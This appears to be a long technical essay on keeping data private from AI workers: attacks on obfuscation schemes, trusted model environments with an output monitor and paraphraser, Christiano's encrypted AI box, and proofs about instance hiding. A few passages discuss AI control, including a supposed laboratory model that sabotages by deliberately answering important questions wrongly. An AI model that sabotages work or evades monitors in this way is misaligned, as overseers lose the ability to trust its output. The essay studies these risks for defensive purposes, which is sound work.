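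Adding noise does not make the method secure. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, studied systems where the client decrypts shuffled results that lay on a known grid of values before noise was added. The noise must be less than half a grid step for the client to get correct answers, so the client can remove it by rounding. With 5,712 queries, they recovered every layer of a small image-recognition model, except for the order of the numbers. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a similar failure in ArrowCloak, which disguises a company's private model weights outside sealed hardware. An attack recovered at least 99.92% of the secret shuffle.

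AloePri adds protections that these schemes lack, so the attacks do not necessarily break it. But even an unbreakable disguise of this kind would hide the client's data only from the host, because the model must still compute the same answer it would without the disguise.

### Letting the model read everything

Another approach lets the model read the data but restricts what information can leave the environment where it runs. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls such a setup a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Much of cryptography exists because people who distrust each other have no third party they all trust, and the paper suggests that a model could fill that role.

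Their simplest example is an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt asking which of two numbers is bigger, and a rule that the model may answer only "first" or "second". Each then enters their wealth. Although the model receives both numbers, its answer can reveal at most one bit of information because there are only two options. Cryptography already solves this puzzle, but a model could also compare two research plans or two contracts, for which nobody can write a practical circuit.

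The proposal has three requirements:

- **No memory.** The model must retain nothing from one use to the next.
- **Controlled information flow.** The parties must be able to fix what goes in and out, and to check that the environment runs the agreed model and prompt.
- **A capable and trustworthy model.** It must be able to do the task, and must do it as the parties expect.

As an example, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with the model built into it. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprint, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, limit its answers to a number from 1 to 10, and switch it off afterwards to erase its memory. Existing hardware only partly meets these requirements. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography. They think this is partly unavoidable because a request in ordinary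 language is often too vague to define a mathematical function, so nobody can prove that the model computed it correctly.

Duddu and He built a working version, which they call a Trusted Model Environment. The model runs in sealed hardware, so the host cannot read the data. But the people who ask it questions might still trick it into revealing another person's secrets. The system therefore adds several protections:

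1. Before deployment, the developers train the model to withhold sensitive details even while an adversary manipulates its internal numbers to draw them out.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks every answer for sensitive details, including hints and paraphrases.
3. If the monitor finds any, a paraphraser rewrites the answer without them.
4. The model pads its output to a fixed length, so that nobody can infer anything from how long it took.
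5. The hardware signs fingerprints of the model, the inputs and the outputs, so the parties can check what ran.

They tested three applications. In one, people ask questions about someone else's confidential document. In another, several parties find out which categories their private lists have in common. For instance, three doctors could learn that they all prescribe blood thinners and anti-inflammatory painkillers without disclosing the individual drugs. In the third, the model searches a private database. It reads every record in a fixed order and takes notes on the relevant ones, so the host cannot tell from the pattern of memory access which records were relevant.

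The table shows the range of results across three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Leakage is the share of answers that revealed sensitive details, directly or indirectly, when the questions were designed to extract them. Answer quality measures agreement with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Application | Leakage, unprotected | Leakage, protected | Quality, unprotected | Quality, protected |
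|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 59–100% | 1–3% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Categories in common | 49–100% | 2–4% | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Database search | 80–100% | 0–3% | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 |

The unprotected models already ran in sealed hardware, which hid data from the host but did almost nothing to hide it from other users. The special training was not enough on its own either. In the database search, it raised one model's leakage under indirect questions from 67% to 89%. Adding the monitor and paraphraser brought leakage down to 5%.

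True leakage is probably higher than the table shows. Only names, places, dates and contact details that an automatic detector flagged as sensitive could count as leaks, so anything it missed was left out. The judge used to find indirect leaks was also the same kind of model as the monitor, Qwen3-8B, so it may well have missed the same hints. Duddu and He do not analyze side-channel attacks on the hardware.

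The protections take far less time than encryption. Answering a question about a document took two to three seconds, the monitor added about nine, and a rewrite added another 29. But the database search scales badly because the model has to read every record, and Duddu and He consider searching more than 100,000 records prohibitive.

In this system the model has access to more information than anyone else. The owner of a document need not see the questions, and the people asking need not see the document, but the model receives both. The monitor and the paraphraser are also readers. This arrangement suits the takeover firm, which mainly wants to keep its plan from the provider. For a laboratory that suspects its model of sabotage, the main benefit is the limit on output. A model that can only answer "first" or "second" cannot hide a flaw in a program, but it can still recognise an important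 question and deliberately give the wrong answer.

### Protecting the world from the model

In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed using encryption the other way round, to shield the world from a dangerous AI. The operators would run the AI under homomorphic encryption and keep the secret key away from it. All its output would be ciphertext, so no efficient observer could distinguish it from a harmless program's output, and the AI could not persuade or threaten anyone.

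To get some use out of the AI, the operators would ask it to design a successor that a program could certify as safe. The certifying program would also run under encryption, and the operators would decrypt only a single bit indicating whether the design had passed. If it had, they would run the successor, still encrypted, and decrypt its output.

Readers objected that the certifying program was the weak point, since nobody knew how to write one, and Christiano agreed that writing one was probably very hard. The operators would also have to keep the key from leaking through side channels. Even if everything worked, the AI in the box would have all the information it needed, because Christiano planned to provide it, and would read that information as easily as if there were no encryption. The box is also far beyond current technology, because AR-HE takes nine minutes to produce one token with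 GPT-2 small, and an AI able to design its own successor would be vastly larger.

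## Why can a worker not judge what it cannot read?

In every system so far that produced a summary or a judgement, a model either had the readable text or was the function a host ran on the encrypted text. Better engineering will not change this, because a worker whose view contains no information about a text can only guess the answers to questions about it. The proof takes a few lines.

### When the view does not depend on the input

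Let X be the input, V the worker's view and A its answer. The view includes the instructions, all messages and the worker's own random choices, so V determines A. Suppose V is independent of X, which means that any given view has the same probability whatever the input is. Then

P(A = a | X = x) = Σ P(A = a | V = v) × P(V = v)

where the sum runs over all possible views v. Without independence, the last factor would be P(V = v | X = x). With it, x does not appear on the right-hand side at all, so the worker gives each answer with the same probability for every input.

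Suppose someone holds 17 and 88, two of the three shares of the first hospital's patient count, and has to say whether the count is above 50. Every pair of shares is equally likely whatever the count is, so any rule this person uses will give "yes" exactly as often for a hospital with 3 patients as for one with 97.

A worker's answers may still be right by luck or from background knowledge. If 70% of pension funds are in deficit, a worker that always answers "deficit" will be right 70% of the time without opening any notes. No worker with an independent view can do better. But this is a judgement about pension funds in general, so the takeover firm learns nothing about its target from it. A more capable model would not help, because the equation holds for any way of turning views into answers.

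Independence has to hold for everything the worker sees, though. If an encrypted note's file name includes the name of a struggling airline, a worker could reasonably guess "deficit" from that alone.

### How much the view must contain

A worker may see only part of a text, such as a note with some of its figures removed. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano proved in the 1950s, gives the least information a worker needs for a given accuracy. It measures information in bits. One bit settles a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a question with 16 equally likely answers takes four bits.

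Suppose the firm asks which of 16 bands the pension shortfall falls into. All the bands are equally likely, and the firm accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time. Anyone who has the worker's view can work out the worker's answer, so their remaining uncertainty about the correct band has at most two parts:

- They do not know whether the answer is right. For an event with a probability of 10%, this uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits.
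- If the answer is wrong, they do not know which of the other 15 bands is correct. That is at most log₂ 15 = 3.907 bits, but it matters only 10% of the time, so it adds 0.391 bits on average.

The view must supply the rest, which is 4 − 0.469 − 0.391 = 3.14 bits. The same calculation for other error rates gives these minimums:

| Wrong answers allowed | Information about the answer that the view must contain |
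|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 bits |
| 1% | 3.88 bits |
| 10% | 3.14 bits |
| 25% | 2.21 bits |
| 50% | 1.05 bits |
| 93.75% | 0 bits |

The last row is blind guessing, which is right once in 16 times.

These bits are about the answer, not the whole note, which contains far more than four bits over its twenty pages. A worker given only the line stating the shortfall could answer perfectly, but somebody would have to read the note to find that line.

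### Information that is present but out of reach

Encryption stops a worker because extracting the information from the ciphertext would take too much computing. Fano's inequality does not explain this obstacle, because an observer with unlimited time could decrypt a public-key ciphertext. In Fano's sense, an encrypted pension note therefore contains all the information the worker needs.

Semantic security, the guarantee that a ciphertext helps no efficient observer, covers this case. Suppose half of all pension notes report a deficit, and an efficient worker can tell from the ciphertext alone whether a note does, with probability 1/2 + δ. An adversary could then use this worker to win the guessing game that defines semantic security:

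1. The adversary draws notes at random until it has one with a deficit and one without, which takes three draws on average. It can read these notes, so it knows which is which. All the notes have the same length.
2. It submits both notes and receives an encryption of one of them, chosen by the toss of a coin.
3. It shows the ciphertext to the worker. If the worker answers "deficit", the adversary names the note with the deficit, and otherwise it names the other one.

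Because the coin is fair, the worker sees the same mixture of notes as usual and is right with its usual probability. The adversary therefore wins with probability 1/2 + δ, using little more computation than the worker does. Semantic security rules this out unless δ is negligible, so a worker that was reliably right even 51% of the time would break the encryption. If a worker placed 90% of encrypted notes in the correct one of 16 bands, the adversary could choose two notes from different bands and win at least 90% of its games.

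This argument depends on the encryption being secure, which nobody has proved. That security rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI models are now one of the ways to test that assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had separately published a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier methods. CKKS, the usual scheme for encrypted language models, relies on lattices of this kind. The algorithm is not a practical threat at present. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*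 (2026) estimates that using it against even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, but the group expects the attack to improve. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin called for other mathematical foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

A model that broke the encryption could judge the pension note, of course. It could do so because it could now read it.

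### Does encrypted evaluation refute the argument?

A host that runs a language model on an encrypted pension note returns the right summary, so it may seem to have judged a text it cannot read.

But the summary it returns is also encrypted. If an adversary in the guessing game ran the same computation, it would get an encryption of "deficit" or "no deficit" but could not tell which, so it would be no closer to winning. Encrypted evaluation is therefore consistent with the argument above, which rules out only an answer that the worker can read.

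The quality of the encrypted summary also does not depend on the host's understanding. Moving the job to a host run by pension experts leaves the summary the same, while replacing the language model with a better one improves it. The judgement comes from the model, which is a function that takes the note as its input. So the worker either reads the input itself or mechanically runs a function that reads it.

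Judging can be separated from reading when the rules for judging can be complete, as with the Boston pay statistics. An expert can then write the rules without seeing the data, and a host can apply them under encryption. Rules for summarising a pension note would have to cope with wording that the expert did not foresee. Only language models do that well, so the task would again need a function that reads the note.

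A more promising workaround is for the client to keep a secret and combine it with the worker's answer. In Beaver's multiplication method, for example, a published number is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know the random number subtracted from it. An answer that is independent of the input can therefore still be useful to a client who knows how to correct it. A short formula is enough to correct an arithmetic result, but to correct a summary, the client would have to turn a summary of one text into a summary of another, and it is hard to see how to do that without reading the second text.

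### The same conflict in machine learning

Researchers ran into a related conflict between privacy and usefulness when they tried to hide training data. Suppose a hospital wants outsiders to train a diagnostic model on its X-rays without seeing them. In instance encoding, the hospital transforms every image and publishes the results, which anyone can use to train an ordinary model. Turning every image into the same blank square would make the data perfectly private but useless for training, while leaving the images unchanged would keep them useful but give no privacy.

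*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proves two limits on the cases in between. Both concern an adversary who tries to tell which of two inputs produced an encoding.

One theorem covers any way of encoding a whole dataset. It assumes that a model trained on the encoded data gets at least 51% of balanced yes/no labels right on ordinary images, and that the encoding works for more than one labelling rule, including a rule and its exact opposite. Under these assumptions, some pair of n-image datasets has the same labels and differs in only one image, yet an adversary can tell their encodings apart with an advantage of roughly 1/(3n) over guessing.

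The proof starts with two datasets labelled by opposite rules. Models trained on their encodings make opposite predictions, so the adversary can nearly always tell the two apart by training a model and testing it. We can turn one dataset into the other by replacing one image at a time, in about 3n steps split into three stages, each consistent with a single labelling rule. Since the first and last datasets are easy to tell apart, at least one step must make a noticeable difference.

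With 1,000 images, the guaranteed advantage is only about 0.03 percentage points, which is too small to concern most patients. It is still too large for semantic security, because 1/(3n) is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The other theorem gives the adversary a much larger advantage but assumes more. It assumes that the hospital encodes images separately from their labels, that a trained model can predict an image's label from its encoding, and that the same encodings are useful for many unrelated questions. Suppose there are 200 yes/no questions, and the models get 10% of the answers wrong. The adversary has one encoding and wants to know whether it came from a particular X-ray. It runs all 200 models on the encoding and compares their answers with the true answers for the X-ray. About 20 answers should disagree if the encoding came from that X-ray, and about 100 if it came from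 an unrelated image.

Suppose the adversary accepts an X-ray as the source when fewer than 40% of the answers disagree. The proof then guarantees that it accepts the true source at least 75% of the time and an unrelated image at most 1% of the time. In general, the gap between these two rates is at least 0.99 − ε/γ, where ε is the models' error rate (here 0.1) and γ is the cut-off (here 0.4). An encoding's source becomes easier to identify as the encoding can answer more questions.

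An encoding made for a single question can avoid this. The hospital could replace every X-ray with the word "fracture" or "no fracture", which discloses only the diagnosis and is still perfectly useful for learning it. But the hospital would have to make the diagnoses first. Carlini and colleagues proved more generally that if an encoding serves one question and the adversary cannot tell apart images with the same answer, then one can extract an almost perfect classifier from the encoding. Likewise, someone who can reduce a pension note to only the answer already has the answer and does not need an AI worker.

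Neither theorem applies to homomorphic encryption, because the adversary in the proofs has to read the trained model's predictions. If the hospital encrypts its images, the trained model and its predictions are encrypted too.

### How the InstaHide images came back

Carlini and colleagues also attacked a working system, *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020). InstaHide disguises each private image by blending it with another private image and several public ones in random proportions, then flipping the sign of each pixel value at random. It uses fresh images and flips every time, which its designers compared to a one-time key. Models trained on the disguised images were almost as accurate as models trained on the originals, and the scheme won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

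The sign flips imitate a method that does work. Adding a random bit to a secret bit, modulo 2, hides the secret completely, just as random shares hide a patient count. But a pixel value has a size as well as a sign, and randomly flipping the sign leaves the size visible. For example, 0.3 becomes either 0.3 or −0.3.

InstaHide's designers released 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge. Each encoding blended two private images with four public ones, so each private image was in about 100 of them. The attack took three steps:

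1. The attackers dropped all the minus signs, which undid the sign flips at the cost of losing the original signs.
2. They trained a neural network on other images to judge whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time. They compared all the encodings with one another, sorted them into 100 groups, and checked the groups with another network that was right 96% of the time.
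3. They solved for the 100 images that best explained all the encodings, treating the public images as random noise. The published labels helped, because InstaHide had blended them in the same proportions as the images.

In under an hour, the attack produced nearly identical copies of all 100 images. Blending in more public images would have made the attack easier, since a mixture of many images behaves more like plain noise. Releasing only one encoding of each image would not have been safe either. In a test that blended four images, three of them public, attackers who knew the collection of public images identified all three in 69% of cases and could subtract them.

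Huang and colleagues added a note to their paper that its security analysis might need revision. They had claimed only that InstaHide made recovering the images difficult, never that it was as strong as standard encryption.

### Later attempts

*NeuraCrypt* (2021) disguises chest X-rays differently. It cuts each image into patches, passes them through a neural network whose random weights are secret, and shuffles the results. The paper also describes an ideal encoding, which would replace each X-ray with a random other X-ray that has the same diagnosis. That would be private and useful, but it again requires knowing the diagnoses. *NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021) proved that anyone with such an ideal encoder and a learning method that works on its output could build an almost perfect classifier from only two labelled images.

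They also broke the real scheme. They began with a network that could classify, with up to 80% accuracy, whether an encoded patch came from a given original. They used each partial success to improve the next attempt until they had matched each of the 14,643 X-rays in a public challenge to its encoding. This took less than six hours on one machine.

NeuraCrypt's designers objected that the attackers already had the original X-rays in this challenge, so they had nothing left to steal. A harder challenge, in which attackers have only other people's X-rays, remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues replied that cryptographers expect an encryption scheme to stay secure even when the attacker knows some of the original messages, and that a patient can easily get their own scan. They conceded that their attack did not work on encoded images alone. But a hospital cannot take back an encoded image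 it has published, so the encoding would also have to resist future attacks.

The same problem affects text. Several systems replace the numbers that represent each token with a fixed substitute, much as AloePri replaces the tokens themselves. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) treated the disguised text as an unknown foreign language in *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs*. They recorded which substitutes tend to occur near one another, did the same for words in public texts, and matched the two patterns. If a substitute appears near others in the way that "pension" appears near "trustees" and "deficit", it probably stands for "pension".

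The attack needed no secret keys and no examples of disguised text paired with the original, but the attacker had to know how the system divides text into tokens. The recovered text scored above 80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely two texts match on a scale from 0 to 100. Giving each user a new set of random substitutes would not remove this weakness, because the model relies on the patterns of use to interpret the text.

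More recent work tends to accept the theorems and aim for weaker guarantees. In *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) start from the result that no encoding can be both useful and strongly indistinguishable. They then calculate the minimum error in any attempt to reconstruct an image from its encoding. Suppose an encoding preserves information about one feature of an image with a strength of 100 and another with a strength of 1. If we leave aside what the attacker knows beforehand, an earlier bound averages the strengths first and guarantees an average squared error of at least 2/(100 + 1), or about 0.02. The new bound treats the features separately and guarantees at least (1/100 + 1/1)/2, or about 0.5.

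This improves on testing a disguise against known attacks, since the bound holds for every attack, given some assumptions about the data. But it still does not achieve what the theorems rule out. A blurred X-ray can differ from the original in every pixel and still show the fracture, so Hwang and colleagues extend their bounds to measures closer to what people notice in an image.

### What the worker need not learn

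The argument so far requires the worker to learn enough to determine its answer, but not the rest of the input or why anyone wants the answer. Fano's inequality requires it to learn at least 3.14 bits about the size of the pension shortfall, but nothing about the takeover. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reconstruction attacks, where a limit on leakage caps how many bits a system releases but does not determine which ones.

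Sometimes the worker has to see the whole input but still learns nothing about the purpose of the request. Suppose the firm asks whether the sentence "The trustees has agreed a recovery plan" is grammatical. The worker needs every word, since the mistake is that "has" doesn't match "trustees". But a student, an editor or a bidder could have sent the same sentence, so the worker can't tell from it why the firm is asking.

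If all of them are equally likely to send exactly this request, the worker's view is independent of the purpose. The equation from the beginning of this section then applies with the purpose in place of the input, so the worker cannot do better than guess what the request is for, however capable it is and however closely it reads the sentence. This secrecy is perfect in the same sense as that of the hospital's shares, and it needs no encryption.

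Real requests rarely meet this condition exactly, because people with different purposes tend to send different texts. For example, anyone who checks the grammar of the draft takeover offer learns about the takeover.

The firm also cannot keep its purpose secret from the worker if the answer has to depend on it. Suppose a buyer and a student need different summaries of the pension note, and the worker has to write the right one 90% of the time. If the two are equally likely to be asking, the worker's view must contain at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about which one it is. The firm can avoid disclosing this by ordering both summaries and discarding one.

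## Which problems can be solved in disguise, with proof that nothing leaks?

A client can sometimes get the answer to its own problem by asking a solver about a different one. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, 1989) describes a player A who wants to know f(x) but lacks the computing power to find it, and a player B who can compute f for any input. A turns x into some y, asks B for f(y) and uses the answer to work out f(x), without B being able to infer x. This is called instance hiding. It is the closest that rigorous theory comes to an AI worker with readable input, because B sees y in the clear and understands it completely.

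### An example with small numbers

A discrete logarithm is an exponent in modular arithmetic. Modulo 23, the powers of 5 are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8 and so on, running through every number from 1 to 22 before repeating. The discrete logarithm of 8 is 6, because 8 is the sixth power in this sequence. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still raise 5 to a given power quickly, but finding the exponent from the result is much harder.

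Suppose a client wants the exponent of 8 without showing the solver an 8:

1. The client picks a random exponent from 0 to 21, say 9, and computes 5^9 = 11.
2. It multiplies 8 by 11, which gives 88, or 19 modulo 23, and sends 19 to the solver.
3. The solver finds that 19 is 5^15 and returns 15.
4. The client subtracts 9 and gets 6.

This works because multiplying two powers of 5 adds their exponents. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the client adds 22, since the powers repeat every 22 steps. The client can also check the result by computing 5^6, so it would detect a wrong answer.

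The solver learns nothing about the 8, because the client could have sent 19 whatever its number was. The table shows how four different numbers lead to the same question.

| Client's number | Random exponent | Multiplier | Question sent | Client's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 15 − 9 = 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 21 | 19 | 15 − 13 = 2 |
| 7 | 18 | 6 | 19 | 15 − 18 + 22 = 19 |
| 14 | 16 | 3 | 19 | 15 − 16 + 22 = 21 |

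Each of the 22 possible numbers has exactly one random exponent that turns it into 19, and the client picks that exponent with probability 1/22. What the solver sees is therefore independent of the client's number. As with a multiplication triple, each random exponent is safe to use only once. If the client used the exponent 9 for both 8 and 2, the solver could divide one question by the other and learn that the first number was four times the second.

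This secrecy does not depend on discrete logarithms being hard, since the solver can compute them. In October 2026, researchers in Bochum published a faster algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, a version of the problem whose difficulty protects many internet connections. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, nobody has publicly used it to recover a key. Better algorithms may let clients do without a solver, but they will not expose questions that clients have already asked.

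The solver knows what kind of problem it is solving. If somebody keeps asking for discrete logarithms, it may guess that they are trying to break encryption keys, even though the content of each request is perfectly hidden. By contrast, a plain request to summarise a pension note reveals the note's content but not the takeover behind it.

### Random self-reducibility

Functions that allow this kind of disguise are random self-reducible, which means that a client can find the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs. *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, by Feigenbaum and Fortnow, gives a general definition that allows the client several questions. The client must get the right answer for at least three quarters of its random choices. Each question, taken alone, must have a probability distribution that depends only on the length of the input. This distribution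 does not have to be uniform, although it is in the example.

The client can raise the chance of a correct answer above three quarters by repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer. Feigenbaum and Fortnow show that 24t repetitions reduce the chance of error to at most 2^−t, so 480 repetitions bring it below one in a million.

Random self-reducibility also limits sabotage. Suppose a solver gives wrong answers for 10% of the numbers from 1 to about 22 million to spoil one particular client's work. Because the questions are random, the solver cannot target that client's number. Each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, and a client that can check the answer tries again with a new exponent. A laboratory that distrusts its own model would want this protection for safety research.

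For the same reason, anyone who can compute a random self-reducible function on most random inputs can compute it on every input with a little extra work, so no input is especially hard. Cryptographers value this because it means a randomly chosen key is about as hard to break as any other.

### Why one solver is not enough for many puzzles

Many practical puzzles have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check all 44,850 pairs in a proposed group in an instant, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possibilities.

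NP is the class of yes/no problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The general version of the Facebook puzzle is NP-hard. Abadi and his colleagues proved that no NP-hard problem has a one-solver scheme that hides everything except the input's length, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

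The proof also shows how to use a disguise to convince other people of an answer. Suppose somebody publishes a single hint, that the discrete logarithm of 19 is 15. Someone can then prove that the discrete logarithm of 8 is 6 by disclosing only the random exponent 9. Anyone can check that 8 × 5^9 is 19 modulo 23 and subtract 9 from 15 to get 6. The same hint works for all 22 numbers, because each can be multiplied by some power of 5 to give 19.

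A one-solver disguise for the Facebook puzzle would likewise give a short proof of the right answer for every network of a given size, including networks where the answer is no. Listing the 300 friends proves a yes answer. But nobody knows how to give a short proof that a network contains no such group, and most complexity theorists doubt that one always exists.

The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how many alternating choices it takes to state them. "Is there a group of 300 mutual friends?" takes one choice, "Is there a first move that wins against every reply?" takes two, and questions about longer games take more. Suppose every NP problem had short proofs for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, even if checking the "no" proofs required a short hint that depended only on the input's length. Then every problem in the hierarchy could be restated with three alternating choices, which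 is what it means for the hierarchy to collapse to its third level.

Nobody has proved that the hierarchy does not collapse. If P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, the whole hierarchy collapses, so a proof that it does not collapse would also prove P ≠ NP. That problem was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines.

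The barrier to instance hiding rests on an assumption that most experts accept, but a widely used assumption about the same problems has just turned out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how long NP-hard problems take. Aaronson then lowered his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% in November, when both companies proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. He gave the 96% estimate in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and did not rule out a proof soon.

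Feigenbaum and Fortnow extended the barrier to clients that ask many questions, provided they prepare all of them in advance. The hint in their proof records, for each question, how often the answer is yes over all the client's random choices.

Suppose the client asks 10 questions, and a prover wants to show that a network has no group of 300 friends. A checker makes the random choices for 9,000 runs of the scheme, and the prover supplies all the answers. The prover has to show an actual group for every yes, so it can lie only by turning a yes into a no. If the network did contain a group of 300 friends, the prover would have to lie in practically every run, which means at least 900 lies about one of the 10 questions. The hint gives the expected number of yes answers to that question, and the checker tolerates a shortfall of only 600. The chance that random variation hides the lies is less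 than one in a hundred million.

This argument fails if later questions depend on earlier answers, because one lie can change all the questions that follow. Feigenbaum and Fortnow could handle only a small number of rounds, which grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and left the general case open.

Difficulty alone does not prevent a problem from being disguised. The hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory are at least as hard as anything in NP, yet they have been proved random self-reducible when the reduction can use several questions. These problems have an algebraic structure that NP-hard problems seem to lack.

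### Allowing a tiny error

The original proof requires perfect hiding. If the question's distribution may vary even slightly with the input, a few inputs might never lead to the question in the published hint, which would then be useless for them. For decades it was therefore unknown whether the result would still hold if the hiding had a tiny statistical error, too small for any observer to exploit.

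The same limit applies when the solver must also convince the client that the answer is yes, as Mu and Vasudevan (2024) showed in *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*. They replaced the single hint with several sample conversations between client and solver. For each conversation, a prover shows what share of the client's possible random choices would make the client accept. Averaging over the samples keeps an occasional bad one from deciding the result. This gives interactive proofs for both yes and no answers, so the polynomial hierarchy would again collapse if the problem were NP-hard.

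They also found that if a problem that is hard on average has a useful scheme of this kind, then one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, but no one has proved that they exist.

Homomorphic encryption is consistent with this because it hides data only from hosts with limited computing power. Mu and Vasudevan leave as an open problem how much instance-hiding proofs could achieve with this weaker secrecy. They also wonder why research on instance hiding nearly stopped after a few years while zero-knowledge proofs became a large field. Zero-knowledge proofs appeared at about the same time, but they protect the solver's secrets instead of the client's.

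### Several solvers that do not talk

A client can disguise many more problems if it uses several solvers and can stop them from communicating with each other. Beaver and Feigenbaum proved in 1990 that every function with a yes/no answer has an instance-hiding scheme with n + 1 solvers, where n is the number of bits in the input. Their proof does not rely on any unproved assumption.

The client first writes the function as a polynomial. Suppose it has two secret bits, x and y, both 1, and wants to compute "x and y", which is the polynomial xy. It could do this alone, but the steps are the same for a function it cannot compute. Working modulo 101, the client picks a random number for each bit, 40 for x and 73 for y. It adds each number to its bit once to make the first solver's question, twice for the second solver's and three times for the third's.

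| Solver | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1 + 40, 1 + 73) = (41, 74) | 41 × 74 = 4 |
| Second | (1 + 80, 1 + 146) = (81, 46) | 81 × 46 = 90 |
| Third | (1 + 120, 1 + 219) = (20, 18) | 20 × 18 = 57 |

The answers lie on a curve of degree two, which three points determine. The curve's height at zero is the answer the client wants. Here that height is 3 × 4 − 3 × 90 + 57 = −201, which is 1 modulo 101, so "1 and 1" is 1.

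Each solver sees two uniformly random numbers, which are Shamir shares of the client's bits. If the first two solvers show each other their questions, they can double the first question, subtract the second and get (1, 1), the client's input.

Some functions are already polynomials. One is the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant except that it adds all the terms instead of subtracting half of them. For an n-by-n matrix, the permanent has degree n, so the client can recover it from the permanents of n + 1 random matrices, and each solver gets an ordinary question about a matrix. Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic result about this function in November 2026. As Aaronson explains, no circuit of additions and multiplications whose size is polynomial in n can compute the permanent, so a client limited to such circuits needs help.

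For other functions, a later version of the method reduces the number of solvers to about n/log n, or about t times as many if up to t may collude. For a text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, this means roughly 600 separate solvers, or more than 6,000 to withstand collusion by any ten. Copies of a model at a single provider do not count as separate solvers.

According to *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), two solvers are enough for any yes/no function if they have no contact even before the client arrives, and some functions need at least two. But in *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions*, Fortnow and Szegedy proved that two solvers cannot handle an NP-hard problem if each applies a fixed rule to its question and returns a single bit, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. They left open whether longer answers would help.

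The client also needs to know that the answers are correct. It can check a discrete logarithm itself, but in the polynomial method a wrong answer would produce a different curve, and the client may not notice. Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup (1991), in *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, solved this with 2(n + 1) solvers that prove their answers correct without learning the client's input. Their method covers every problem for which both yes and no answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. If the solvers collude, however, they can uncover the input and make the client accept a false answer.

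### What ordinary language lacks

To disguise its pension note in this way before an AI worker summarises it, the takeover firm needs a random change that makes the worker equally likely to see any possible note. The worker must be able to summarise the disguised note, and the firm must be able to turn that summary into a summary of the original with much less work than writing one from scratch. Multiplying by a random power of 5 meets these conditions for discrete logarithms, but nobody knows an operation that meets them for letters, contracts or pension notes.

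Moving each letter a random number of places along the alphabet would give perfect secrecy. "Fund" might become "qzkt" or, with equal probability, any other four-letter string. But a reader who sees only random letters can't answer the question they encode.

The firm could get a readable disguise, at least in theory, by numbering every sensible note of a given length and replacing its own note with the one a random number of places down the list. The worker would then receive a sensible note, with every note on the list equally likely. It might be about a Danish brewery whose pension fund has a surplus. Even a very good summary of that note would bring the firm no closer to a summary of its own. With discrete logarithms, the client can recover its own answer because it knows exactly how far apart the two answers are.

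The missing part is therefore the relation between the answers to the original and shuffled questions, more than the shuffling itself. Changing the names in a note does preserve such a relation, since the firm can put the right names back into the summary, but it leaves the rest of the note unchanged.

The theorem that every function has a scheme with several solvers applies to language models. If a model always chooses its most likely next token, every bit of its summary is a fixed yes/no function of the text. For a note of 1,000 characters, the basic scheme would use 8,001 solvers, and the questions sent to them would total only about 100 megabytes. But the solvers would have to evaluate a polynomial that, written out, has a term for every text for which the answer is yes. There could be as many as 2^8000 terms, and nobody knows a practical shortcut for a language model.

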